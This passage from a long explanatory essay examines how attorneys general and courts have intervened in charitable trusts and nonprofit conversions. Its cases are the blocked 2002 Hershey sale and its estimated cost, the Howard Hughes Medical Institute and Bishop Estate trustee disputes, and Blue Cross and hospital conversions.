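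Cadbury Schweppes, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra also had unusual gains on July 25, so something besides the sale may have lifted food and candy companies that day. After allowing for this, Klick and Sitkoff still found an abnormal gain of 22.6 percent in Hershey's shares. That estimate may be too low. The shares had risen abnormally by about 8 percent over the previous two days, perhaps because news of the sale had leaked, but Klick and Sitkoff sensibly left that rise out because the company had also reported good earnings on July 23.

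### From percentages to dollars

At $78.30 a share, Hershey was worth $10.7 billion. Klick and Sitkoff took 25.5 percent of that to calculate a loss of $2.7 billion for all shareholders. The trust owned 32 percent of the stock, so its share of that loss was about $870 million, which they rounded down to $850 million. The public shareholders, whom charity law does not protect, bore the rest.

Both figures are somewhat too high because Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5 percent rise to the company's value after the announcement, although the rise was measured from the price before it. At that earlier price of $62.50 a share, the company was worth about $8.5 billion. A 25.5 percent rise on that is $2.2 billion, of which the trust's part is $0.7 billion. Multiplying the $15.80 rise in the share price by about 137 million shares gives the same total.

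Two other measures give a rough range:

| Measure of the loss | Per share | All shareholders | The trust's 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when the trustees dropped the sale | $8.81 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Rise when the news broke | $15.80 | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Wrigley's bid compared with the price before the news | $26.50 | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

The lowest figure is surely an underestimate, because by September 17 investors already doubted that the sale would happen. Klick and Sitkoff distrust the highest one because Wrigley's managers may have been willing to overpay to run a bigger company. An overpayment in cash would still benefit a charity, but Wrigley was offering to pay partly in its own stock, which would probably have lost value if investors thought the price too high.

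Klick and Sitkoff blame the loss on Attorney General Fisher. Judging by the daily figures, the court order itself seems to have caused only a small part of it. The shares regained 3.0 percent the day after the injunction, when newspapers quoted lawyers who expected an appeal to succeed. They had lost more between July 30 and August 5, when abnormal returns totaled −6.6 percent, although none of the daily falls was statistically significant. That week, before Fisher went to court, residents began to organize, and both he and his Democratic opponent in the governor's race came out against the sale. The loss is better attributed to the whole political campaign, in which Fisher was the most powerful of many participants.

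### Why investors preferred Hershey without the trust

Klick and Sitkoff call the trust's loss an *agency cost*, the value that owners or beneficiaries lose when the people managing their property have little incentive to manage it well. The trustees held three-quarters of the votes, so they could have made the company's managers do whatever would raise its value. If the trustees had been doing so, investors should not have welcomed the prospect of a sale so strongly.

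Another possible explanation is that the trustees made the company too cautious because the school depended on its dividends. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor was so worried about swings in cocoa prices that he rationed the company's products and built silos to store beans instead of adding factories to meet demand. Alternatively, investors may have expected a buyer to pay extra for control. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trust lost out under each explanation, because trustees who could not make the company worth more could have sold it to someone who would pay more.

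That reply works for the trust, but it is less convincing for society as a whole. Judge Morgan had predicted that a buyer would earn back its premium by cutting jobs. To the extent that he was right, some of the shareholders' gain would have come from workers, and blocking the sale redistributed wealth without destroying it. Klick and Sitkoff answer that each of the company's 13,700 workers would have had to value the status quo at $199,000 to outweigh the shareholders' loss. The corrected figures lower this to about $160,000, which is still high for an average worker, since most would probably have kept their jobs after a sale.

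They also divide the trust's own loss by the town's population and get $67,000 per resident, or about $55,000 after the correction. They suggest the trust could have sold its shares and given the whole gain to the town. The comparison shows how expensive the protection was, but the trust couldn't have made that gift because its deed reserved its income for the school.

### The founder, the town and the surplus

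Share prices cannot show whether Milton Hershey wanted his trust to control the company forever, but his abandoned merger of 1929 suggests that he did not insist on it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* adds that he considered selling more than once and always meant his wealth to go first to the orphans. Klick and Sitkoff go further and argue that courts should not defer to a founder's wishes indefinitely, because the public subsidizes charitable trusts through tax exemptions. Defending the 2002 sale does not require that argument, because the deed allowed the sale.

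The study also leaves out what the company meant to the town. August Memmi, a township supervisor, told Florida Trend that residents took pride in the Hershey name and that "if Hershey goes away, we lose that identity." That would have been a real loss for residents even if no one had been laid off, but the trust exists to educate children, many of whom come from elsewhere.

The trust's surplus raises a harder objection, that the extra money might not have benefited any child. In 2002 the trust's $5.8 billion of assets earned about $119 million in interest and dividends, or 2 percent. At that rate, another $700 million would have brought in $14 million a year. Klick and Sitkoff concede that the extra money would not have affected the school's daily operations, and they cite a biographer of Milton Hershey who found that the school served no more children at the start of 2005 than in 1963.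 They think the trustees and the attorney general could be so relaxed about losing money because the surplus meant that no classroom had to close.

The loss still matters despite the surplus. Morgan himself had found in 1999 that the Hersheys' main intention was to care for as many children as the trust's income would allow. On that reading, the surplus should be spent on children the school has not yet admitted. If the trustees were slow to admit them, the remedy was to press for a larger school, which a smaller endowment would not help.

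### Holding Hershey or holding the market

Most investment experts would have advised the trustees to diversify even if no buyer had offered a premium. Klick and Sitkoff explain why with an example of ten companies that have the same expected return and whose actual returns are unrelated. Owning all ten gives an investor the same expected return as owning one, but with a tenth of the variance, a measure of how widely returns spread around their average.

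Hershey's share price has grown more slowly than the S&P 500 since the trust's planned sale collapsed on September 18, 2002. Hershey closed that day at $65.00, or $32.50 after adjusting for a two-for-one stock split in 2004, and the S&P 500 was at about 870. By the end of June 2026, Hershey's shares were at $174.08, according to HoldingsIntel, a website that compiles investors' filings. The S&P 500 had reached 7,665 by mid-October 2026, according to market prices published alongside Tiarsmith's *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock* (2026). Hershey's price thus rose to 5.4 times its 2002 level, or about 7.3 percent a year, while the index rose to 8.8 times its level, or about 9.5 percent a year. Dividends would raise both figures. The comparison is rough because the end dates are more than three months apart, but Hershey's shares would have needed to reach about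 $286 to match the index's growth.

The trustees' alternative was to accept a bid and reinvest the money. Nestlé and Cadbury offered about $75 a share in cash, or $37.50 adjusted for the split. Invested in the index, that would have grown to about $330, nearly twice what a Hershey share is worth now. However, a school would not put everything into stocks. The reinvested cash would have had to grow about 6.7 percent a year, before dividends, to match the shares the trust kept. The index easily exceeded that rate, but a cautious portfolio heavy in bonds might not have.

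The result also depends heavily on the period measured. In October 2007 the trust's chairman complained that Hershey's stock had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002. In August 2016, Fortune reported that the shares had returned 384 percent to the trust, including dividends, compared with 133 percent for the index. The starting date favors the index, because stocks in general had been falling for two years and were close to their low. By December 2024 the shares had lost about a third of their value from a 2023 peak, according to Bloomberg's *What Is the Hershey Trust and Why Can It Block Takeover Deals* (2024).

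These results cannot show whether the trustees were right in 2002, since they had to decide without knowing the future. The case for diversifying was that Hershey might collapse, and its survival is only weak evidence that the danger was small. Sitkoff could therefore still criticize the trust's "breathtaking concentration" in the 2016 article that reports those excellent returns. The comparison also cannot show how Hershey would have done under another owner, but it does rule out defending the attorney general's intervention on the ground that the trust has since earned enough from Hershey to make up for the lost premium.

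### Later bids and the trust's present stake

Cadbury and Hershey began informal merger talks in January 2007. The talks ended after the trust publicly repeated that it would keep its controlling interest. Hershey tried to buy Cadbury in 2010, according to the economics website Econlib, but Kraft Foods outbid it and later spun off much of the business into a snack company, Mondelez.

In June 2016 Mondelez offered $23 billion for Hershey, and Hershey's board of directors unanimously rejected the offer. Fortune (2016) suggested that the timing was opportunistic, because the attorney general's office was investigating the trust and the attorney general was in trouble herself. The trust held 81 percent of the votes at the time. Mondelez returned with a preliminary offer in December 2024. The trust rejected it as too low, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Hershey’s Main Owner Rejects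 Mondelez’s Offer as Too Low* (2024).

The trust still has about the same voting power as in 2002. Hershey's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 148.1 million ordinary shares and 54.6 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, as of February 2026. The trust owns nearly all the Class B shares. Its trustee also reported holding 1.3 million ordinary shares in mid-2026, after selling 610,000 in three months. The trust's combined holdings make up about 28 percent of the company's stock and 79 percent of its votes.

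At the June 2026 price, the trust's Hershey stake is worth about $9.7 billion. Tiarsmith puts the trust's total assets at about $23.6 billion, so the stake is roughly 40 percent of the total, down from well over half in 2002. The trust is better diversified than it was, but few advisers would recommend having that much of an endowment in one company.

The trust could diversify much further without giving up control. Holders of Class B shares can exchange them for ordinary shares. Counting votes alone, the trust could exchange and sell about 36 million of them, worth some $6 billion, and still have a majority of the votes with only a tenth of the company's stock. Pennsylvania's amended statute protects trustees who make this kind of partial sale on reasonable terms. But as long as the trust keeps control, it forgoes the premium that a buyer would pay for it, which is the loss that Klick and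 Sitkoff tried to measure.

### Whom the precedent protects

Blocking the sale most obviously protected Hershey's managers. As long as the trust refuses to sell, no outsider can buy the company and replace its leaders, however badly they run it. In 2002 the chief executive, Richard Lenny, openly disagreed with the trustees' plan to sell. Managers still have to satisfy the trust, which can be demanding. In late 2007 the trust publicly criticized the company's "unsatisfactory performance" and replaced most of the board, and Lenny stepped down.

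The town kept the company's headquarters but did not get secure jobs. In February 2007 Hershey announced that it would close a third of its assembly lines, cut 1,500 jobs (12 percent of its workforce) and open a factory in Mexico. Fisher had gone to court in 2002 to prevent layoffs and plant closings, but they came under the owner he had fought to keep. A buyer might have cut even more. But neither the injunction against selling shares nor the statute that followed barred the company from closing factories.

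The charity doesn't need the attorney general's help to refuse a bidder. It has nearly four-fifths of the votes and can do so on its own, as it apparently did in 2024. The events of 2002 added a check on trustees who want to sell, which could be valuable if a future board tried to sell for too little or to a friend. But the check also makes a good sale harder, because any bidder must now allow for delay and a possible lawsuit, and may offer less as a result. If the trustees really did reject Mondelez over the price, they would presumably accept a high enough offer, and Pennsylvania's attorney general would again have to decide whether to defend the school or the town.

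## Can courts put new people in charge of a charity?

When an attorney general blocks a sale, the same people still run the charity. Courts can replace them, but rarely do so on an attorney general's complaint alone. A Delaware judge appointed a new board for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1984 because its only trustee had died. All five trustees of Hawaii's Bishop Estate lost their posts in 1999, after the federal tax authority threatened to revoke the estate's tax exemption. Pennsylvania's attorney general had no similar federal threat to rely on with the Hershey trust and had to negotiate changes to its board.

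### The Howard Hughes Medical Institute

Howard Hughes, the aviator and industrialist, founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in December 1953 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation for medical research. He gave it all the stock of Hughes Aircraft, which made military electronics. His motives were mixed at best. According to the reporter Joel Brinkley's *The Richest Foundation* (1986), the Air Force had given Hughes 90 days to sort out the management of his defense business or lose its contracts, and he set up the institute on the ninetieth day. The institute began with an $18 million debt, and for ten years most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft went to another Hughes company. It spent about $63 million supporting research in the 23 years before Hughes died, less than $3 million a year, according to Wernick's short history, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*.

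The institute's charter put a trustee in control and provided that the first trustee would name any successors. Hughes was the first trustee, and he never named a successor. In his last years he lived in seclusion and communicated even with his lawyers through a few aides, who passed on most messages by word of mouth. When he died in 1976, it was unclear who had the right to run the institute. Whoever won that right would also control Hughes Aircraft, which by 1982 had 64,300 employees and $4.4 billion in sales.

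An executive committee of Hughes's associates was managing the institute and claimed to have inherited his powers. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, a cousin of Hughes who was administering his estate, asked the Court of Chancery to make Lummis the trustee. The committee responded by amending the charter to abolish the office of trustee. A year later, in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the court dismissed Lummis from the case because only the attorney general could bring it. If the attorney general had not sued, the committee would probably have kept control.

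The committee relied on a sentence in the bylaws that gave it the trustee's powers "in the absence of a Trustee". The bylaws were valid only if Hughes had approved them, and nobody had direct evidence of whether he had approved this sentence. In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), Chancellor Grover Brown explained that the attorney general had to prove Hughes had never approved it. Hughes had signed a resolution adopting the bylaws on March 18, 1971, but his lawyer did not draft the disputed sentence until about two weeks later. None of the people who would have handled a later approval remembered one. Hughes had also been furious about a similar sentence in an earlier set of bylaws, and had forced two committee members to resign over it. Brown concluded that Hughes had probably never approved the new sentence.

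The committee also argued that its members, as the only managers left, had automatically become the institute's governing body. Brown agreed with the attorney general that this was like saying an agent becomes the principal when the principal dies. Hughes had let the committee manage the institute but had kept control himself, including the right to decide who would manage it. After his death the committee was only a "caretaker board". Brown held that the court had to fill the vacancy because the public had an interest in how the charity was run.

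Brown decided to appoint several trustees because he did not trust himself to choose one person for so much power. According to a memo by the institute's research director, George Cahill (1985), Brown accepted four nominees from each side, and those eight elected a ninth. Bartholomew Dalton, a 30-year-old deputy attorney general, found the state's candidates by searching published lists of rich and influential Americans for people "not intimidated by large sums of money". His candidates included Lummis and Hanna Gray, the president of the University of Chicago. The institute's four included both remaining members of the old committee. One of them, George Thorn, became chairman of the new board.

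The new trustees first met in May 1984. By January 1985 they had decided that prudence required them to diversify, since Hughes Aircraft was the institute's only significant asset. They were also under pressure from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which had long argued that the institute did too little research to deserve its tax status. The Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985) reported that this dispute would eventually have forced a sale anyway.

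In June 1985 the trustees chose General Motors over Ford and Boeing as the buyer of Hughes Aircraft. GM agreed to pay about $5.2 billion, of which $2.7 billion was cash and the rest was a new kind of GM stock whose value the company guaranteed for three years. The price was nearly 20 times Hughes Aircraft's yearly profit, while many of its competitors were worth 10 to 15 times theirs. The sale closed on December 20, 1985.

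The institute thus gave up complete control of a company for a high price, as Hershey's trustees wanted to do in 2002. Control had done little for its purpose. Owning a manufacturer of radar and missiles does not advance medicine, and the executive committee had simply accepted the decisions of the company's managers. The money, by contrast, paid for a great deal of research:

| Year | The institute's spending |
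|---|---|
| 1975 | $4 million |
| 1981 | $18 million |
| 1983 | $56 million |
| 1986 (planned) | more than $180 million |
| 2025 | $847 million |

The last two figures cover medical research alone. The 2025 figure comes from HHMI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025), which also report net assets of $27.6 billion. Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1986 and 2025, so spending also grew in real terms, but by much less than the table shows.

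The new trustees deserve only part of the credit. Spending had already tripled between 1981 and 1983, partly because the institute's officers hoped to impress the judge, according to Brinkley. The old committee had also hired Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, as a consultant. It told the court it would add him and three other prominent outsiders as members even if it won the case. After the sale, tax law required the institute to spend at least 3.5 percent of its endowment each year, or about $180 million, whoever ran it. In 1987 the institute settled with the IRS by paying $35 million and promising to spend another $500 million on research over the next decade.

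Still, the trustees got a good price for the company and built an institution that lasted. The court had appointed its eight trustees for life, and Gray, the last of them to retire, chaired the board from 1997 to 2010. When she left, HHMI had fourteen Nobel laureates among its roughly 320 investigators. Some critics thought such eminent scientists would have found funding elsewhere, but the research budget was plainly serving the charity's purpose, which was hardly true of the institute under Hughes.

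### Hawaii's Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop's will created the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust, in 1884. By the 1990s the trust was Hawaii's largest private landowner and also held interests in businesses. Its sole beneficiary, the Kamehameha Schools, educated more than 3,000 children of native Hawaiian descent. Each trustee earned about $1 million a year.

The institutions that should have supervised the five trustees had close ties to them. The justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court chose the trustees, supposedly as private citizens, and then judged cases involving them, as the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Legacy Betrayed* (2006) recounts. One trustee, Richard Wong, had been president of the state senate, and another, Henry Peters, had been speaker of the house.

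On August 9, 1997, the Star-Bulletin published "Broken Trust", an essay by four prominent Hawaiians and the law professor Randall Roth. Smyser's *Hawaii's World* (1999) describes it as an account of a "spoils system" at the Bishop Estate. Soon afterward, Governor Ben Cayetano ordered his attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. By October 1998 she had asked the probate court to remove all five trustees. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Unusual Move, Hawaii Seeks to Remove Trustees of Embattled Bishop Estate* (1998), she accused them of mixing their personal interests with the estate's, draining its assets, mismanaging its school and obstructing her investigation.

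The trustees were meanwhile negotiating with Bronster and a court-appointed reviewer over how the estate should be run. In a court order of October 2, 1998, they agreed to hire a chief executive within 180 days and stop running the estate themselves through "lead trustees". By the deadline of March 31, 1999, they had not hired a chief executive and had no plan for the court to approve.

The IRS moved faster. In January 1999, after auditing the estate for several years, it sent notices of proposed tax adjustments. Judge Kevin Chang read them in private and found that the trustees' personal interests conflicted with the estate's, so in February he appointed five special trustees to deal with the audit. In April the IRS told them that it would negotiate only if the regular trustees resigned or the court removed them, and that it would otherwise start to revoke the estate's tax exemption. The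 IRS has no power to remove a charity's trustees, but losing the exemption would have cost the estate $750 million, according to an estimate that the Honolulu Star-Bulletin reported in *Preserving estate's tax-exempt status* (1999).

On May 6 another judge, Bambi Weil, permanently removed one of the five trustees, Lokelani Lindsey. *Judge Removes Lindsey* (Daysog, 1999) reports that she was the first trustee in the estate's history to be removed this way. The next day Chang temporarily removed Lindsey, Wong, Peters and Gerard Jervis, and accepted Oswald Stender's resignation.

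Chang did not decide whether the IRS's accusations were true. In his *Order Regarding Order to Show Cause Regarding Special Purpose Trustees' Report* (1999), he accepted as sensible the special trustees' conclusions that the estate needed to negotiate and that the IRS would not negotiate while the old trustees stayed. By refusing to resign, the four were putting the estate's tax exemption at risk, which was itself a breach of their duty. They had also knowingly missed the deadline for hiring a chief executive. Wong and Peters argued that new trustees would need at least a year to understand the organization. Chang expected some disruption but thought the estate's experienced staff would limit it.

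His order also gave the trustees ten days to prove that they had resigned any company directorships they held because of the estate's ownership or voting power.

In another case, this reasoning could let a federal agency force out trustees who have done nothing wrong. The agency would only have to threaten the charity's exemption, because trustees who stayed on in the face of the threat would breach their duty. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Trustees Ousted in Hawaii* reported that some critics saw the ruling this way. But Chang's removals were temporary, and the trustees kept their right to a full hearing before any removal became permanent. He had also read the IRS's notices and found that many of its main claims arose from the trustees' own decisions. The trustees were also poor judges of whether the charity could do without them, since they earned $1 million a year from it.

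On April 28, nine days before Chang's order, the state senate voted 14 to 11 against confirming Bronster for another term. Cayetano had said the question was whether senators would punish her for "having the temerity to take on the big boys". Wong denied lobbying against her, according to Daysog's *Trustees deny influence on Senate* (1999). In *A senator's vote against Bronster* (1999), David Matsuura, one of the senators who opposed her, blamed inefficiency and delay in her office. Cayetano's suspicion was reasonable, since two trustees had once led the legislature, but the evidence was circumstantial. The vote did not save the trustees, because by then the IRS and the probate court were pursuing them too.

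The last two former trustees stopped fighting their dismissals in December 1999. That month the court approved a settlement in which the estate paid the IRS more than $9 million and kept its tax exemption. In return, the interim trustees accepted "an extraordinary degree of oversight" by the IRS for five years (*Bishop Estate to Pay IRS $9-Million but Retain Its Tax-Exempt Status*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 1999). An insurer later paid $25 million to settle the state's dispute with the former trustees.

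### The Hershey agreements of 2013 and 2016

Ten of the Hershey trust's seventeen board members left after the failed sale of 2002, but complaints about the board continued. In 2006 the charity bought a money-losing golf course from local business executives, doctors and lawyers for $12 million, two to three times its value in an appraisal commissioned by the charity's own trustee. It then spent $5 million on a clubhouse and restaurant. The attorney general's office began investigating in 2010, the year newspaper articles about the charity's spending first appeared. In 2011 a former board member, Robert Reese, alleged in a court petition that several trustees had held an interest in the course.

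Attorney General Kathleen Kane ended the investigation in May 2013. Her office said it had found no evidence "sufficient to establish the breach of fiduciary duties", as quoted in the Hershey Trust Company's announcement (2013). The office accepted that the price was reasonable given the school's plans for the land, but it obtained new rules on pay and outside board seats. LeRoy Zimmerman, a former chairman and former attorney general of Pennsylvania, had earned about $500,000 a year from the boards of the trust company, the chocolate company and a resort company that the trust owns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Settlement ends Hershey Trust probe* (2013).

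Within three years Kane's office was investigating whether the trust had kept its promises. In 2016 it asked for three resignations and for pay cuts in line with the 2013 agreement, and later threatened to sue to remove the trustees. By then the board members were investigating one another. Since mid-2015 they had spent more than $4 million of the charity's money on outside law firms. One firm charged $650,000 for an investigation that cleared Robert Cavanaugh, a former chairman, of breaking the conflict rules when one of the trust's money managers gave his son a well-paid summer internship.

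The two sides reached a new agreement in July 2016. The table compares its main terms with those of the 2013 agreement. It draws on Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* and an official statement in FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016).

| | 2013 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | $30,000 a year, plus $4,500 for each board meeting longer than four hours | $110,000 a year, or at most $80,000 for members who also sit on the chocolate or resort company's board |
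| Extra pay for the chair | $10,000 | Up to $30,000 |
| Conflicts of interest | No favors worth over $100 from suppliers to members or their families; no donations to candidates for attorney general or the local Orphans' Court | Clarifies the existing policy |
| Other board seats | At most three members on the chocolate company's board; nobody on all three boards | Keeps both limits |
| Notice to the attorney general | 30 days before property deals above $250,000 | Adds 30 days before the election of any new member |

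The 2016 agreement also limited board members to ten years, with a possible one-year extension. Cavanaugh and two others had to leave by the end of 2016, and another two by the end of 2017. The board was to grow to thirteen members.

The pay terms were less strict than they look because the new salary roughly matched what members who did not sit on the chocolate company's board already earned. Two such members, Velma Redmond and Robert Heist, had averaged about $113,000 and $101,000 a year over the previous four years, judging by figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Critics assail Kane's latest attempt to reform the Hershey School board* (2016). Under the 2013 formula, an ordinary member would have needed about eighteen long meetings a year to earn $110,000. The new salary removed that reward for holding more meetings.

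The term limits also had a precedent. In 1994, to settle an earlier investigation, the trust had announced a limit of two five-year terms, yet by 2016 Cavanaugh had served for fifteen years. The trust had also promised in 1994 to look for board members with experience in education and child development. The 2013 and 2016 agreements both asked for "best efforts" to find them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in 2016 that the board still lacked such members. A repeated promise to try is very hard to enforce, unlike an agreement that five named people will leave by a fixed date, which anyone can check.

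Kane was in a weak position to demand more. She was awaiting a criminal trial, and because she had lost her license to practice law, her deputy signed the agreement. She did not make the board members repay the legal fees, which her office regarded as part of a "legitimate dispute". Ric Fouad, a former student who campaigns for changes at the trust, told Reuters that "a broken oversight office can't fix a broken charity" (republished by Fortune as *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement*, 2016). A court later convicted Kane of leaking grand jury information and lying about it, and she resigned.

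### Why Delaware and Hawaii went further than Pennsylvania

Judges can put new people in charge of a charity much more easily when there is a vacancy, because they are reluctant to remove board members but cannot leave a charity without a board. Brown had to find only that nobody had inherited the right to control the Hughes institute, not that anyone had mismanaged it. Seven years later, Delaware's Supreme Court left Fred Kirby in charge of his family's foundation even though he had violated its certificate.

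The Bishop Estate's trustees could afford to fight, and they kept their posts for 21 months after a newspaper essay prompted the state's investigation. Roth told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) that the courts had grounds to suspend them a year and a half earlier. The IRS finally made delay more expensive for the estate than removal, which gave Chang a reason to act before Bronster's accusations went to trial. Scandal also prompted the Hershey investigations, but no second agency was threatening that trust, so its board members could negotiate when they would leave.

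How the replacements were chosen mattered as much as the departures. In Delaware the attorney general nominated half of the first eight trustees, and in Hawaii the court appointed the interim ones. The Hershey board continued to elect its own members, but Pennsylvania's attorney general gained a month to review each candidate. That review might keep out an obviously bad choice, but it would not put a child welfare specialist on the board.

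New trustees did the most for a charity's purpose at the Hughes institute, which had spent little on research while its fortune was tied up in an aircraft company. In Hawaii, the clearest early gain was that the schools kept their tax exemption. At Hershey, the agreements dealt mainly with pay, perks and length of service, and the trust's assets kept growing faster than its enrollment. Between the first agreement in 2013 and the second in 2016, assets rose from about $10 billion to $12.3 billion and enrollment from about 1,800 to 2,000, so assets per student rose from roughly $5.6 million to $6.2 million.

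## What did states win when nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became businesses?

Attorneys general have far more experience with hospitals and health insurers than with chocolate or aircraft companies. City Limits, a New York news magazine, reported that 166 nonprofit health organizations had merged with or become for-profit companies in the three decades to about 2002. Where officials insisted on an independent valuation, charities received money that would otherwise have stayed with the company or its managers, in one case more than $3 billion. Officials were less successful at keeping hospitals and insurers doing the work their founders intended, and a grantmaking foundation usually took the nonprofit's place.

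### Why nonprofits converted

Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance plans in the 1930s. As Governing's *Stinging the Blues* describes, the early plans accepted anyone, sick or healthy, at the same premium, and states gave them tax breaks in return. Commercial insurers later attracted the healthiest customers with lower prices, and many of the Blues began choosing their customers too, so they already behaved much like their competitors by the time they wanted to become businesses.

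They also wanted capital, which a nonprofit cannot raise by selling shares. The Blues as a whole earned a profit margin of 0.8 percent in 1999, compared with 2.5 percent for those with publicly traded shares. Many plans merged, and their number fell from 110 in 1982 to 45 around 2001. Their national association required members to be nonprofits until 1994, when it changed its rules at the request of Blue Cross of California.

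The need for capital does not explain every conversion. Kaiser Permanente, the country's largest nonprofit health maintenance organization (HMO, an insurer that arranges its members' care), considered converting but decided against it. Its chief executive said it had enough capital to compete, according to Consumer Reports (2013), whose advocacy arm campaigned for charities to receive full value in conversions. Managers and directors could also make a great deal of money from a conversion by buying the business cheaply and then selling shares to the public at a higher price.

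### How California's attorney general lost a case before trial

California's attorney general made that accusation against an HMO called FHP, which his office had been trying to police for years. In February 1977, an earlier attorney general, Evelle Younger, sued FHP and its managers, seeking repayment and the removal of its trustees. They settled in April, and FHP's officers and directors agreed not to do business with FHP without the attorney general's written approval.

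At FHP's urging, the legislature exempted health plans from the state's charity supervision act in 1979, as Judge Turner explained in *Van de Kamp v. Gumbiner* (1990). By 1983 lawmakers had given the Department of Corporations sole authority over such plans. Younger himself had begun this transfer because he thought the department was better equipped to regulate an industry.

In 1985 the department let FHP become a for-profit company. A competitor, Maxicare, went to court, claiming that it had offered to buy FHP's assets and that the department had refused to act on the offer. The new attorney general, John Van de Kamp, joined in. He accused FHP's insiders of undervaluing its assets so they could collect the true value when they sold shares to the public. He also alleged that nine deals with the insiders' own businesses had cost the charity more than $80 million.

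No court decided whether these accusations were true. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of Van de Kamp's case because the legislature had taken away his authority over health plans. It also held that the new statutes, which the charity had lobbied for, overrode the 1977 settlement in which the charity had promised to submit to an attorney general's supervision.

### Blue Cross of California

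The Department of Corporations, which had approved FHP's conversion, was much stricter with Blue Cross of California. In 1993 Blue Cross moved most of its business into a subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold some of the shares to the public for $517 million, according to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history on Encyclopedia.com. Blue Cross remained a nonprofit and controlled WellPoint. Its directors and executives at first denied that they owed the public anything.

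Blue Cross later offered $100 million to charity. Gary Mendoza, the state's Commissioner of Corporations, refused to approve a conversion on those terms. He hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on how new foundations should work, according to Consumer Reports. After more than three years of dispute, Blue Cross agreed in 1996 to give its entire value to charity, about $3.2 billion, or 32 times its first offer.

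The money went to two new charities, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the Endowment initially received $900 million and the Foundation $2.1 billion. Together that is $3 billion, slightly less than the total usually reported.

Consumer groups helped Mendoza by campaigning throughout, and WellPoint's political mistakes also helped him. The company told a leading legislator that he did not understand the market, and it annoyed Governor Pete Wilson by hesitating to join an insurance pool he was promoting. According to Governing, the law also favored Mendoza. A nonprofit's assets must keep serving a charitable purpose, so the argument was mainly about how much those assets were worth.

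WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, saw the payment differently, saying charity had benefited from "our good performance". The managers probably had increased the value of the business, but managers of an ordinary company do not own the growth they produce, and Blue Cross had paid its managers for their work. Blue Cross had also grown with the help of tax breaks that its for-profit competitors did not receive.

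The charities received part of the payment in WellPoint stock, so they would share in any later gains if the consultants had undervalued the company. At FHP, insiders stood to keep any such gains. WellPoint's stock price roughly tripled in the years after the conversion. By about 2001, the two foundations had endowments of more than $4 billion and had given away more than $600 million, which together is at least $1.4 billion more than they started with.

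### What other states received

Other states got much less, and some of the money did not go to health care. The table uses figures Governing reported around 2001.

| State | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | $3.2 billion | Two health foundations |
| Missouri | Stock later worth about $400 million | A health foundation |
| Wisconsin | $250 million | The state's two largest medical schools |
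| Virginia | $175 million | The state's general fund |
| Colorado | $155 million | A health foundation |
| Connecticut | $41 million | A health foundation |
| Nevada | $1.5 million | A children's health foundation |

These plans differed in size, so the amounts alone do not show which officials bargained well. Nevada clearly did poorly, though. Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, and Nevada's regulators did not have its plan valued before the assets left the state. When the Colorado plan later converted, Nevada had no claim on the proceeds.

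Missouri recovered from a similar mistake. Its regulators let the St. Louis Blue Cross plan move about 80 percent of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, and only later realized that the charitable assets had gone with it. The plan sued the attorney general and the insurance commissioner to keep the assets, and lost. In Georgia, the insurance commissioner approved a conversion before the attorney general could value the plan's charitable assets. Nine consumer groups challenged the conversion and won a settlement estimated at $70 million.

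Colorado tested the price of its nonprofit health insurer by letting companies bid. Anthem, another insurer, first offered $100 million, then raised its offer to $155 million to match a competitor. Jack Ehnes, the state's former insurance commissioner, thought bidding was a better guide to a company's value than any hearing. That is usually right, but this auction was unfair because Anthem's contract entitled it to large fees if the Colorado insurer backed out, which discouraged other buyers.

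A state can secure a payment without protecting the charitable purpose behind it. In Virginia, the attorney general negotiated $175 million, which the state used for debt relief.

### California's hospital-sale law

In 1996 California's legislature passed its first statute on hospital conversions, a bill by Assemblyman Phil Isenberg, who had also been a critic of Blue Cross during its conversion. It took effect on January 1, 1997. A nonprofit that wants to sell a hospital to a for-profit buyer now goes through these steps, several of which Consumer Reports' *White Knights* (2013) describes:

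- **Notice.** The nonprofit notifies the attorney general in writing before the sale.
- **Valuation.** The nonprofit or the attorney general hires an expert to value the assets, or the parties establish the value by bidding.
- **Health impact.** The nonprofit files a statement on how the sale would affect the availability of care in the community, or the attorney general commissions one.
- **Public meeting.** The attorney general holds at least one before deciding.
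- **Decision.** The attorney general approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it, after considering whether the price is fair, whether insiders benefit improperly, how the charity will use the proceeds and what will happen to local care.

Under this law, the valuation protects the price the charity receives, and the attorney general can use the health impact statement to justify conditions on the buyer, such as keeping an emergency room open. Buyers have not always kept such promises. The law does little to keep the hospital under nonprofit control, which the attorney general can preserve only by refusing the sale.

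California responded to the Blue Cross dispute with a separate statute for health insurers. The California Health and Safety Code's *Section 1399.72* (2017) bars the state's health-plan regulator from approving a conversion until it finds that the plan's fair market value "is set aside" for appropriate charitable purposes. The regulator therefore could not approve an offer of $100 million from a plan worth $3 billion.

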